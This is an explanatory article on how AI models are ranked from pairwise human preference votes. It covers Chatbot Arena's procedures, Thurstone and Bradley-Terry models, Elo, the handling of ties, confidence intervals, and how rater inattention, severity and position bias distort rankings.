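# Rater incentives and bias in rankings of AI model outputs by pairwise human preference

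## What human comparisons of model outputs are and who makes them

A pairwise preference ranking orders AI models by the choices people make between their outputs. A person reads two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types in) and says which is better. A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, turns many thousands of these choices into one score for each AI model. Public leaderboards rank chatbots this way, and AI developers use the same kind of choice to train new models. The method comes from psychometrics, which measures unobserved quantities, such as ability or preference, from people's responses. Its weaknesses come mostly from the people involved. Raters differ in care and taste, someone has to pay or attract them, and companies have a financial stake in the result.

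### A single comparison

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reproduce a case from the website they run. A user gave two language models a multiple-choice biology question asking for the name of the change between the haploid and diploid forms that all plants have. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". Llama-2-13B-chat, a small model from Meta, gave the same option and added two paragraphs explaining the terms and why the other options were wrong.

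Both answers are correct, so which is better depends on what the user wanted. Someone filling in a quiz may want only the correct option, while someone revising for an exam may want the explanation. Chiang and colleagues count this as a case where a reasonable judge could defend either answer.

A *rater* is anyone, paid or unpaid, who compares outputs this way. A *comparison*, or vote, is one rater's recorded judgment that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better or, where the rules allow it, that the two tie.

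### Why a choice and not a grade

People use ten-point scales differently, so one rater's 7 can be another's 9. Chiang and colleagues asked users to choose between outputs instead, because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Choosing also removes some of the variation in a single rater's judgments. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens. The mood raises both grades, but it need not change which one he prefers.

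In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert graded 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The same experts also compared the paintings in pairs, picking the better one or declaring a tie. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common), averaged 0.795 for rankings from choices and 0.697 for rankings from grades. The gap tended to be larger on the more subjective qualities. The experts had made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 grades, which could have made the rankings from choices more consistent, but these rankings still agreed more when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers. Agreement doesn't show that the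 rankings are correct, and results from five trained judges per kind of painting may not apply to internet crowds judging chatbot answers.

Replacing grades with choices loses information, including how good the answers are in absolute terms. A rater who prefers the first of two dreadful answers casts the same vote as a rater who prefers the first of two excellent ones. Thurstone stated that the zero point of a scale built from choices is arbitrary. The same is true of chatbot scores, since adding 500 points to every model on a leaderboard would leave their order and the gaps between them unchanged. To place their paintings on a 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to use the grades again, taking the paintings whose grades the experts agreed on as fixed points. Chiang and colleagues offered a "both are bad" button as well as one for a tie, which saves a little of this information.

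The data also don't record the reason for a vote. A vote for the longer answer to the plant question could come from a student who learned something from it, a user who takes length as a sign of effort, or a user who clicked without reading either answer. All three leave the same entry in the data, so anyone who wants to know why a model wins has to infer it from patterns across many votes.

### Paid raters and public voters

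People make these comparisons in two settings. In one, AI developers pay for them, largely through vendors, firms that recruit raters and organise their work. The Next Web (2026) names Mercor, Surge and Scale AI as labelling companies that help developers refine their models during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large amount of text, when it learns to behave as an assistant. The paid rater typically follows the developer's instructions and compares outputs that the developer has selected. The developer then uses the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how well people would like an output. Because a reward model can score millions of outputs, far more than human raters could read, the developer uses its scores to train the main model to produce outputs that score highly.

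In the other setting, raters are unpaid. The best-known example is Arena, a public site that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. A *voter* here means an unpaid user of such a site. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the procedure. The voter types any prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. She can continue with the same pair or pick the answer she prefers. The site reveals which models they were only after she votes, and then draws a new pair.

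Anonymity is meant to keep a model's reputation from influencing votes. Arena also lets users compare two named models of their choice side by side, but according to its *FAQ*, the ranking excludes those votes and any cast after users learn the models' names. A model's responses can reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

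By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Arena (2026) reported that on 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard alone was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, 7 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A 7-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of direct comparisons. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) that the whole platform, which also ranks models that make images, video and websites, had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations on the site don't count towards a ranking.

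The two settings also differ in how much work each person does. Chiang and colleagues set their data beside a well-known collection that the developer Anthropic gathered to train its assistant:

| Collection | Conversations | People | Conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 338,704 | 143 | about 2,400 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | about 2.7 |

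A careless or eccentric rater can noticeably affect the data in a pool of 143 people but is unlikely to do so alone in a pool of 90,000. In the larger pool, however, the operator sees only two or three votes from such a rater, which give little basis for deciding whether to trust her.

The settings overlap. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some user feedback with model developers to help them build better models. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under code names. A vote cast out of curiosity can therefore shape a model, much as a paid comparison does.

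### What each party wants

A paid rater wants good pay for her time, which may or may not require reading both answers closely. A voter mostly wants a good model to answer her own question for free, and perhaps enjoys guessing which model it was. The vendor wants to deliver the comparisons a developer has ordered for less than the developer pays, and well enough to win the next order. The developer wants both accurate information about what people like and a high place on the public leaderboard, and these goals can conflict.

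The platform operator needs visitors to vote and wants the public to trust its ranking. Arena describes its mission as measuring and advancing "the frontier of AI for real-world use". It earns its income by selling evaluations, and its customers include developers of the models it ranks.

The last group is the people who read the ranking. They may be choosing a chatbot for a law office or writing a news story about who leads the field, and they want to know which model will serve a particular purpose. They have the least say in how the votes come about.

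### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Evaluating chatbots poses the same problem Thurstone faced when he wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that a judge who compares the same two specimens several times will not always pick the same one. He concluded that the excellence a judge perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value.

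He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two specimens are in quality. The fluctuations often reverse the judgment when the specimens are close but almost never when they are far apart, so the proportion of judgments that favour one specimen gives the distance between the two. If a judge never wavered, every pair would come out 100 to 0, and the data would give the order of the specimens but not the distances between them.

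To get numbers, Thurstone spaced the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In the simplest of the five cases he worked through, the perceived quality of every specimen fluctuates independently and by the same amount, and the standard deviation of that fluctuation serves as the unit. Then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed proportion of wins for specimen 1 below it. The factor √2 appears because two fluctuations enter every comparison. Specimens that split the judgments evenly are at distance zero, and a specimen that wins 76% of the time is about one unit ahead. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, follows the same plan with a slightly different curve.

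Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, warns that comparisons can mislead when some specimens are more ambiguous than others. He imagines three specimens, A, B and C. B and C are equally good on average and both better than A, but judges agree closely about B and disagree widely about C. B might then beat A in 90 or 95% of comparisons and C in only 70 or 80%, although B and C would each win half of their comparisons with each other. A chatbot whose manner divides judges would be like C, and its apparent strength would depend on which opponents it met.

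He also warned about pooling the judgments of a group, which he considered safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The plant question could easily produce such a split. If half the voters always want the bare answer and half always want the explanation, each answer wins 50% of the time and the scale rates them as equal, even though no voter considers them equal.

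### Random error and bias

*Random error* is variation with no consistent direction. A voter who finds two answers about equally good might pick one today and the other tomorrow, but these differences balance out over many votes. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction. For instance, some raters tend to favour the first answer they see or the longer one.

Large leaderboards collect many votes, which reduces random error but not bias. As an invented example, suppose two models give equally good answers, so careful voters split evenly between them. With 100 votes, the observed win rate will typically be about 5 percentage points away from 50%. With 10,000 votes, the typical error is half a point, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Now suppose that one voter in ten always picks the longer answer, and that the first model always writes more. Its expected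 win rate becomes 55%, because it gets half of the 90% of votes cast by careful voters and all of the remaining 10%. More votes bring the observed win rate closer to 55%, even though the answers are equally good.

On the scale that leaderboards use, a 55% win rate is a lead of about 35 points, as large as the gap between the first and fifteenth models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Arena adjusts its scores for style, so this is not an estimate of their error, but it suggests that even a small habit can matter when the leading models are so close.

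Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having graduate students at Berkeley rejudge a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students didn't see the models' names, had a search engine to check facts, and took three to five minutes per battle. Voters and students agreed in 73 to 83% of cases, while pairs of students agreed in 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and took the figures as evidence that the votes are of decent quality.

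That seems fair for individual votes, but the win rates are more troubling. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B, the small model from the plant question, in 81% of battles according to the voters and 87 to 89% according to the students. The sample is small, and the students can make mistakes. But if the weaker model makes more factual errors, overlooking errors helps it nearly every time. That is a bias, and collecting more votes from equally hurried users would not remove it.

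Collecting more votes from the same kinds of users also doesn't make the sample more representative. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A law office that wants to know how its own staff would judge the models would learn little more from ten million of these users' votes than from one million.

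## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes

The votes on a set of models amount to a table of who beat whom, and how often. Ranking the models by overall win rate would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents, so most leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model instead. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. It gives each AI model i a single *strength*, sᵢ, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

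P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Solving for the difference gives

sᵢ − sⱼ = ln( P / (1 − P) )

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that i wins. Strengths are therefore in log-odds units.

In a Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply across a chain of comparisons because differences in strength add. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A beats C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. This lets a leaderboard rank two chatbots that have never been compared directly. It is also a strong assumption, since users' preferences need not follow this pattern.

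Reward models use the same formula, but a neural network computes a strength for each output, whereas a leaderboard has one strength for each AI model.

### From strengths to points

Leaderboards usually publish *scores* on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The natural log of 10 is about 2.303, so one log-odds unit is 400/2.303 ≈ 173.7 points.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
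|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55.0% |
| 70 | 59.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Arena describes the conversion as multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. Adding 1,000 doesn't change the gaps between scores, but multiplying by 400 is right only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so multiplying its strengths by 400 would make every gap 2.3 times too large.

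### Finding the strengths

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed votes as probable as possible. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the probability of the whole set of votes is

L = ∏ P(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ

with the product running over every ordered pair of models. For two models and 60 wins out of 100, L is P⁶⁰(1 − P)⁴⁰, which is largest at P = 0.6. With more models, the pairings have to share strengths, and the fit looks for the best compromise between them.

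L depends only on the differences between strengths, so the votes don't determine the zero point and the analyst has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to 0, while others make the strengths average 0.

At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used this condition in 1929 to score tournaments, and his procedure still works. It gives each model a weight of exp(sᵢ), so that i beats j with probability weightᵢ / (weightᵢ + weightⱼ).

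1. Give every model a weight of 1.
2. Work out each model's expected wins from the current weights.
3. Multiply each weight by the model's actual wins divided by its expected wins.
4. Rescale the weights so that their logarithms average 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing, then take logarithms to get the strengths.

Suppose voters compare each pair of three models, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B in 60 votes, B beats C in 60, and A beats C in 69. A has 129 wins, B has 100 and C has 71. Equal weights predict 100 wins for each model, so the first round changes the weights to 1.29, 1.00 and 0.71, which puts A 44 points ahead of B and B 59 points ahead of C. After five rounds the gaps are 69 and 70 points, and they settle at just under 70 each.

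Modern software reaches the same answer faster by treating the problem as a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose instead that A and C split their 100 votes evenly, while A still beats B in 60 votes and B still beats C in 60.

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Fit predicts | Votes after the change | Fit predicts |
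|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 59.9 | 60 | 53.3 |
| B and C | 60 | 59.9 | 60 | 53.3 |
| A and C | 69 | 69.1 | 50 | 56.7 |

A's lead over B and B's lead over C each shrink from 70 points to 23, and the new scores understate both leads. They also put A 47 points ahead of C, although voters who compared the two directly had no preference overall. All three predicted win rates are wrong by nearly 7 percentage points, but no other set of three strengths has a higher likelihood.

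A reader could not see this from the published scores. If the votes had been 53 for A over B, 53 for B over C and 57 for A over C, each model would have had the same total wins as before, and the fit would have given the same scores. Those votes agree with the formula almost perfectly. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs the win rate for each pair, which Chiang and colleagues estimate separately from the scores.

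If the formula were true, chance would produce a mismatch this large only about 2% of the time with 100 votes per pair. More likely, the models are good at different things. B's users may mostly ask for code, for instance, or C's manner may appeal to people who dislike A's. In the extreme case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60 votes out of 100. Every model then has 100 wins, so the fit gives all three the same score, though no pair is evenly matched.

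Such cycles may be uncommon. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested two collections of comparisons for them and found no statistically significant inconsistency. But such a test uses only which model won each pairing, so it is of little use for finding pairings where the right model won by too much or too little.

### What the formula assumes

The 50–50 example breaks the assumption that one strength per model is enough. Chiang and colleagues give some evidence that real models can break it badly. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from an earlier version of GPT-4 and from Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations, which convert to leads of roughly 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, particularly near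 100%, and the judge was a model. But the gap is so large that any single lead for GPT-4 would depend mostly on how many users asked about programming and how many about films.

The likelihood also multiplies the probabilities of the votes together, which assumes that the votes are independent. Votes cast by the same person aren't, because a rater who likes long answers will favor them repeatedly. This affects the confidence intervals more than the scores, unless a few people supply a large share of the votes.

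A chain of comparisons has to connect all the models. If two groups of models are never compared with each other, raising or lowering all of one group's scores by the same amount fits the votes equally well. For the scores to be finite, it must also be true that however the models are divided into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. A new model that has won all of its first 20 comparisons violates this condition, and the likelihood keeps growing as its strength goes to infinity. To handle such cases, Arena adds a penalty for large strengths, which keeps the solution finite and unique.

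The comparisons linking models can also become sparse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, names retiring models as one cause of unreliable rankings. A retired model is never matched against models added later, so it can be compared with them only through opponents they have in common.

Finally, whether a comparison enters the data must not depend on its outcome. An operator can choose pairs based on earlier votes, as Arena did by concentrating on pairs of similar strength. But if users tended to close the page without voting when a particular model disappointed them, that model's losses would be missing from the data.

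Even a harmless choice of pairs affects the scores when the formula is only approximately true. In the 50–50 example, if A and C had met 1,000 times and again split the votes evenly, the fitted gap between them would have been 7 points instead of 47. To remove this effect, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability of drawing its pair. The scores then approximate what they would have been if every pair had met equally often.

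Chiang and colleagues also derive a score that doesn't use the logistic formula. It adds up the observed log-odds along every chain of pairings that leads to a model, then averages over the chains. The result equals the usual strength if the Bradley-Terry model is true, and it still has a definite meaning if not, even when some models beat each other in a cycle. However, the score requires votes on every pair, and a leaderboard with 427 models has 90,951 pairs.

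### Thurstone's curve and Elo's updates

Thurstone's model uses the normal curve where the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, but the difference rarely matters in practice. If A beats B and B beats C in 60% of votes each, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C in 69.4% of votes, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 69.2%. The predictions differ more when the gaps are large. If both 60% figures were 90%, Thurstone's model would predict that C wins about 5 of every 1,000 votes against A, and the Bradley-Terry model would predict about 12. A leaderboard that mostly pairs AI models of similar strength will seldom have the data to show which curve fits better.

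Elo, the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model but takes the votes one at a time. After each vote, a model's score R changes by

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, E is the expected result at the current scores, and K controls the size of the steps. Take two models that both start at 1,000 points, with K = 32. If A wins the first vote, it moves to 1,016 and B to 984. If B then wins the second, B gains more than A did, because A was now the favourite. B ends on about 1,001 and A on about 999. Had the same two votes come in the opposite order, A would have finished ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit puts the two models level in both cases.

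Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, because they improve and decline. For an AI model that stays the same between releases, the order of the votes is irrelevant to its strength. Arena notes that a score updated vote by vote never converges, while a fit to all the votes together approaches the true strengths, if such strengths exist. In December 2023, when the site had about 130,000 votes, Chiang and colleagues replaced its online Elo ratings with a Bradley-Terry fit, which they found gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

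Daynauth and colleagues compared the two methods with two others, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by recording how uncertain each rating is and changing well-established ratings less. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually to the winner of a randomly chosen match, and a model ranks higher the more time the walkers spend on it. The comparison used two datasets. Chatbot Arena provided 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 matches per model. SLAM provided 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with about the same number for each.

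| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The "order kept" columns give the share of three-model sets that the final ranking leaves in the order i, j, k, among sets where i won most of its votes against j and j won most of its votes against k. No method could reach 100% if the votes contain cycles. The prediction columns give an F1 score, between 0 and 1, for how closely the predicted number of wins in each pairing matched the actual number in the quarter of the votes that Daynauth and colleagues held back.

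Elo predicted better than the Bradley-Terry model on the Arena data, which weakens the case for Bradley-Terry. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Elo's lead to the uneven matches, which they think led the Bradley-Terry fit to overrate dominant models such as GPT-4-Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That explanation is not fully convincing, because nearly 4,000 losses are not rare events, and an unweighted fit makes a model's expected wins equal its actual wins in the votes it was fitted to. The F1 score may also contribute to Elo's lead, since it counts a pairing with a handful of votes as much as one with thousands. On the evenly matched SLAM data, all four methods predicted about equally well.

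Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo, even though it predicted well. Its results varied with the choice of K, and its ranks on the SLAM data remained unstable even after they averaged over more than 1,000 random orders of the votes. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven collections and the Bradley-Terry model for small or evenly matched ones. A public leaderboard is large and uneven, so by their advice Arena should use Glicko. But Glicko still processes results in sequence, and an operator who has to defend a ranking to the companies on it may reasonably want one that doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

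### What to do with ties

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they make up 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets. An analyst can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for each model, or extend the formula to include them.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed an extension in 1967. They assumed that a rater declares a tie whenever the difference she perceives is below some threshold η, so that a model has to win by a margin:

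P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ − η)))

The same formula with i and j exchanged gives the chance that j wins, and a tie takes up the remaining probability. Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(tie) = ν · √( P(i beats j) · P(j beats i) )

Here ν sets how common ties are overall. Among the votes that aren't ties, the Bradley-Terry formula still holds exactly.

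The choice can change the scores a good deal. Suppose A wins 390 of 1,000 votes, B wins 260, and 350 are ties.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 70 points |
| Count half a win each | 45 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 52 points |
| Davidson | 70 points |

Each of these ways of handling ties is legitimate. Dropping ties measures which model wins when users have a preference, while splitting them measures how the models compare over all the votes. If ties were equally common in every pairing, the choice would mostly stretch or shrink the scale, but it can change the order of the models when some tie more often than others. Davidson's version gives the same result as dropping ties here only because the example has a single pair. With more models, a tie pulls the estimated strengths of the two tied models closer together.

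The Rao-Kupper and Davidson methods, like splitting the ties, treat a tie as a sign that two models are close in strength. Tang and colleagues doubted this. They replayed the votes in the order they came in, predicted each outcome from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings either after every vote or only after votes with a winner. Ignoring ties when updating improved the predictions by a relative average of 1.1% for a Bradley-Terry version and 3.0% for Elo, even though the outcomes to predict still included ties. On one dataset, the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry version rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

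Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between two models' ratings barely predicted ties. Ties were less common, by 4 to 11%, only among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps. The prompt mattered more, with ties 37% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 had labelled easiest and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. If two models can both name the capital of France, a tie on that question shows that the question was easy.

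The evidence about gaps is weaker than it looks, because the older tie models also predict only a mild effect. In the Rao-Kupper fit to the 1,000 votes above, ties make up 36% of votes between equal models, 33% at a gap of 100 points and 27% at 200. Arena also favours pairs of similar strength, so the data contain few wide gaps. Tang and colleagues tested systems that update after each vote, and the gain from dropping ties might be smaller or absent in a fit to all the votes at once.

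*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs of models. Estimating a separate parameter for every pair would take far too many votes, so the framework calculates each pair's tendency from a small number of factors for each model. Adding factors makes the predicted ties fit the votes more closely, but part of that improvement can come from fitting noise. The analyst therefore has to choose the number of factors by testing predictions on votes that weren't used in the fit.

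### How uncertain the scores are

With 100 votes per pair, the scores in the three-model example are very rough. A's lead over B is 70 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 127.

The bootstrap is one way to get a confidence interval for each AI model's score. The analyst draws votes at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. She fits the Bradley-Terry model to the new set, records the scores, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. In the simplest version, an AI model's 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its scores.

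The other common way needs only one fit. The textbook formula for the variance of the strengths is H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. A sharp peak means that the votes rule out most other values. This formula relies on the Bradley-Terry model being true. The robust or "sandwich" formula replaces it with

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

where G comes from how far the actual votes fell from the predicted win rates. If the model is true, G and H are about equal and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. If it is false, the sandwich interval is still valid in large samples, but for the strengths that best approximate the win rates. It wouldn't warn anyone that A's 47-point lead over C, in the 50–50 example, has no support in their direct votes.

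Chiang and colleagues tried bootstrap and sandwich intervals on 213,576 past votes and found them nearly identical. They chose the sandwich intervals because these were more stable, somewhat wider in small samples and narrower in large ones. LMArena, as the company was then called, later published its ranking code, which also computes intervals by formula instead of by bootstrap. This and other changes made the code more than 30 times faster. Outsiders can run the code, but they can't reproduce the current scores from start to finish because, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company releases only a fraction of its votes.

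LMArena's published package, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example that uses about 140,000 votes from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 ± 6.5 points. An earlier preview of the same model is second with 1,098 ± 16. Its margin is wider because the votes contain only about a sixth as much information on it. OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079 and an interval of 1,073 to 1,086.

Arena uses such intervals to give each model a "rank spread", which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. Among the ten models in the example, o3 could rank anywhere from second to ninth.

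Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a cautious rule. If two independent scores are each uncertain by 6.5 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 13 points. The difference between the scores is uncertain by only about 9 points, so a gap of 11 would be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. But on a leaderboard with 427 models, about 21 of the 95% confidence intervals would miss the true value. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by widening the intervals until all of them were likely to contain their true values at once.

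### Resampling raters instead of votes

Both methods, as Chiang and colleagues describe them, treat each vote as a separate draw. Suppose ten people each cast ten votes on the same two models, with six always choosing A and four always choosing B. Resampling the 100 votes gives A a win rate of 60%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. But the data contain only ten opinions, so the margin should be about 30 points.

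To get that margin from a bootstrap, the analyst draws raters at random instead of votes, and keeps all of each drawn rater's votes. Some of the new sets will contain eight of A's supporters and others only four, much as new groups of ten people would vary. The equivalent in the sandwich formula is to add up the gaps between each rater's votes and the predictions before squaring, so that gaps in the same direction reinforce each other.

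How much this matters depends on the number of votes per rater. If every rater casts m votes, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ were 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration, Chatbot Arena's average of 2.7 conversations per user would widen the intervals by less than 1%. With about 2,400 comparisons per person, as in Anthropic's collection, the intervals would be five times as wide, and the 338,704 comparisons would give about as much information as 14,000 independent ones. The gap between public and paid data is somewhat smaller than these averages suggest, because some Arena users cast 50 votes or more, and these heavy users add disproportionately to the variance.

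Resampling raters widens the intervals but doesn't change the scores. Adjusting the scores for differences between raters requires extra terms in the model. Either way, the analyst has to know which votes came from the same person. A vendor that pays its raters has this information, but a public site may have only IP addresses, which can make one person with a phone and a laptop look like two people, or a whole office look like one.

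## Which rater errors cancel and which distort the ranking

Resampling raters shows how much the scores would change with a different group of people, but it can't reveal a mistake that most people make. Some mistakes cancel out in a Bradley-Terry fit or only shrink the gaps between models, while others move a model up or down the ranking. We can distinguish these cases by working through the algebra of a single comparison.

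Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add terms for the judge's habits to the Bradley-Terry formula. They wrote it for AI models acting as judges, but it applies equally well to people. With style written out as a separate term, the log-odds that rater r picks output i, which she sees first, over output j are

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = sᵢ − sⱼ + γ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (λᵢᵣ − λⱼᵣ)

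Here γ is the position effect, x measures a feature of style such as length, c is how much raters generally like that feature, and λᵢᵣ is rater r's preference for model i or its kind of answer. An ordinary fit includes only sᵢ − sⱼ, so any part of the other terms that doesn't average out ends up in the estimated strengths.

### Severity

The formula has no term for severity because severity cancels. If a rater marks every output down by αᵣ, the difference she perceives between two outputs is (sᵢ − αᵣ) − (sⱼ − αᵣ) = sᵢ − sⱼ.

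Grades, unlike comparisons, need to be corrected for differences in rater severity. The painting experts whom Zhao and colleagues recruited gave average grades ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. Part of that range may reflect the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different kind. But where severity is the cause, a painting can lose more than a point because a harsh expert graded it. An analyst can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it if the raters' work overlaps enough.

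Severity can still have an effect if raters may call a tie or reject both answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small public site to compare ten models that AI agents had trained. They counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, and 129 of the 1,291 votes they accepted in the first round were of this kind. Under this rule, a harsh voter who often rejects both answers pulls every win rate towards 50%. Raters who often call ties have the same effect if ties also count as half a win. Zhao and colleagues' experts called ties in 0 to 25.7% of comparisons, depending on the expert. A model that wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties would lead by 70 rating points with an expert who never calls ties, and by 52 with one who calls them in 25.7% of comparisons.

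### Inattention

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater either judges a comparison with care or flips a coin. If careful raters would prefer a model with probability p, and a is the *attention rate*, the share of comparisons that raters judge with care, the observed win rate is

1/2 + a(p − 1/2)

At an attention rate of 0.7, a true win rate of 75% becomes 67.5%, and larger leads shrink by a larger proportion.

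| True lead | True win rate | Observed win rate | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 59.9% | 57.0% | 49 points |
| 191 points | 75.0% | 67.5% | 127 points |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 78.6% | 226 points |

Even a perfect model would win only 85% of the votes, a lead of 301 points. Raters differ in how careful they are, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives each one a separate attention rate. But if the operator assigns pairs to raters at random, only the average attention rate affects the expected win rates.

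If raters are equally attentive to every pairing and all pairs meet equally often, inattention doesn't change the order of the models. If some pairs meet more often than others, the order may change, because inattention shrinks big leads proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A is 400 points stronger than C and has met only C. B is 380 points stronger than C but has met only D, a model halfway between B and C that has also met C. If raters pay attention 70% of the time and otherwise vote at random, A's lead over C shrinks to 226 points. The two 190-point gaps between B and C shrink to about 127 points each, so B appears 253 points ahead of C and ranks above A.

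Attention that varies between pairings threatens the ranking more directly. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to C 75% of the time and B to C 72%, which makes A 27 rating points stronger than B. A and C both write long answers, so raters judge only half of those comparisons with care, against 90% of the comparisons between B and C. If the remaining votes are random, the observed win rates against C are 62.5% for A and 69.8% for B. If raters judge 70% of the comparisons between A and B with care, the direct votes still favour A slightly, but a fit to equal numbers of votes on each pair puts B about 5 points ahead. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning (2026)* studies the same problem but treats attention as a multiplier on the difference in strength. In its three-item example, the multiplier is ten times as large for one pair as for another.

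The assumption that inattentive raters vote at random is also optimistic. A rater who is tired or in a hurry may use a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. Her votes then add to the style effect instead of only shrinking the gaps between models.

### Position

Suppose raters favour the first answer by 0.5 log-odds. A model that always appears first gains 87 rating points. If the site randomises the order, each model comes first in about half its votes, and two equally good models still split the votes evenly. A model with a true lead of 191 points wins 83.2% of the time when it comes first and 64.5% when it comes second. The average is 73.9%, which corresponds to a lead of 180 points, so randomising shrinks the lead slightly instead of shifting it by up to 87 points.

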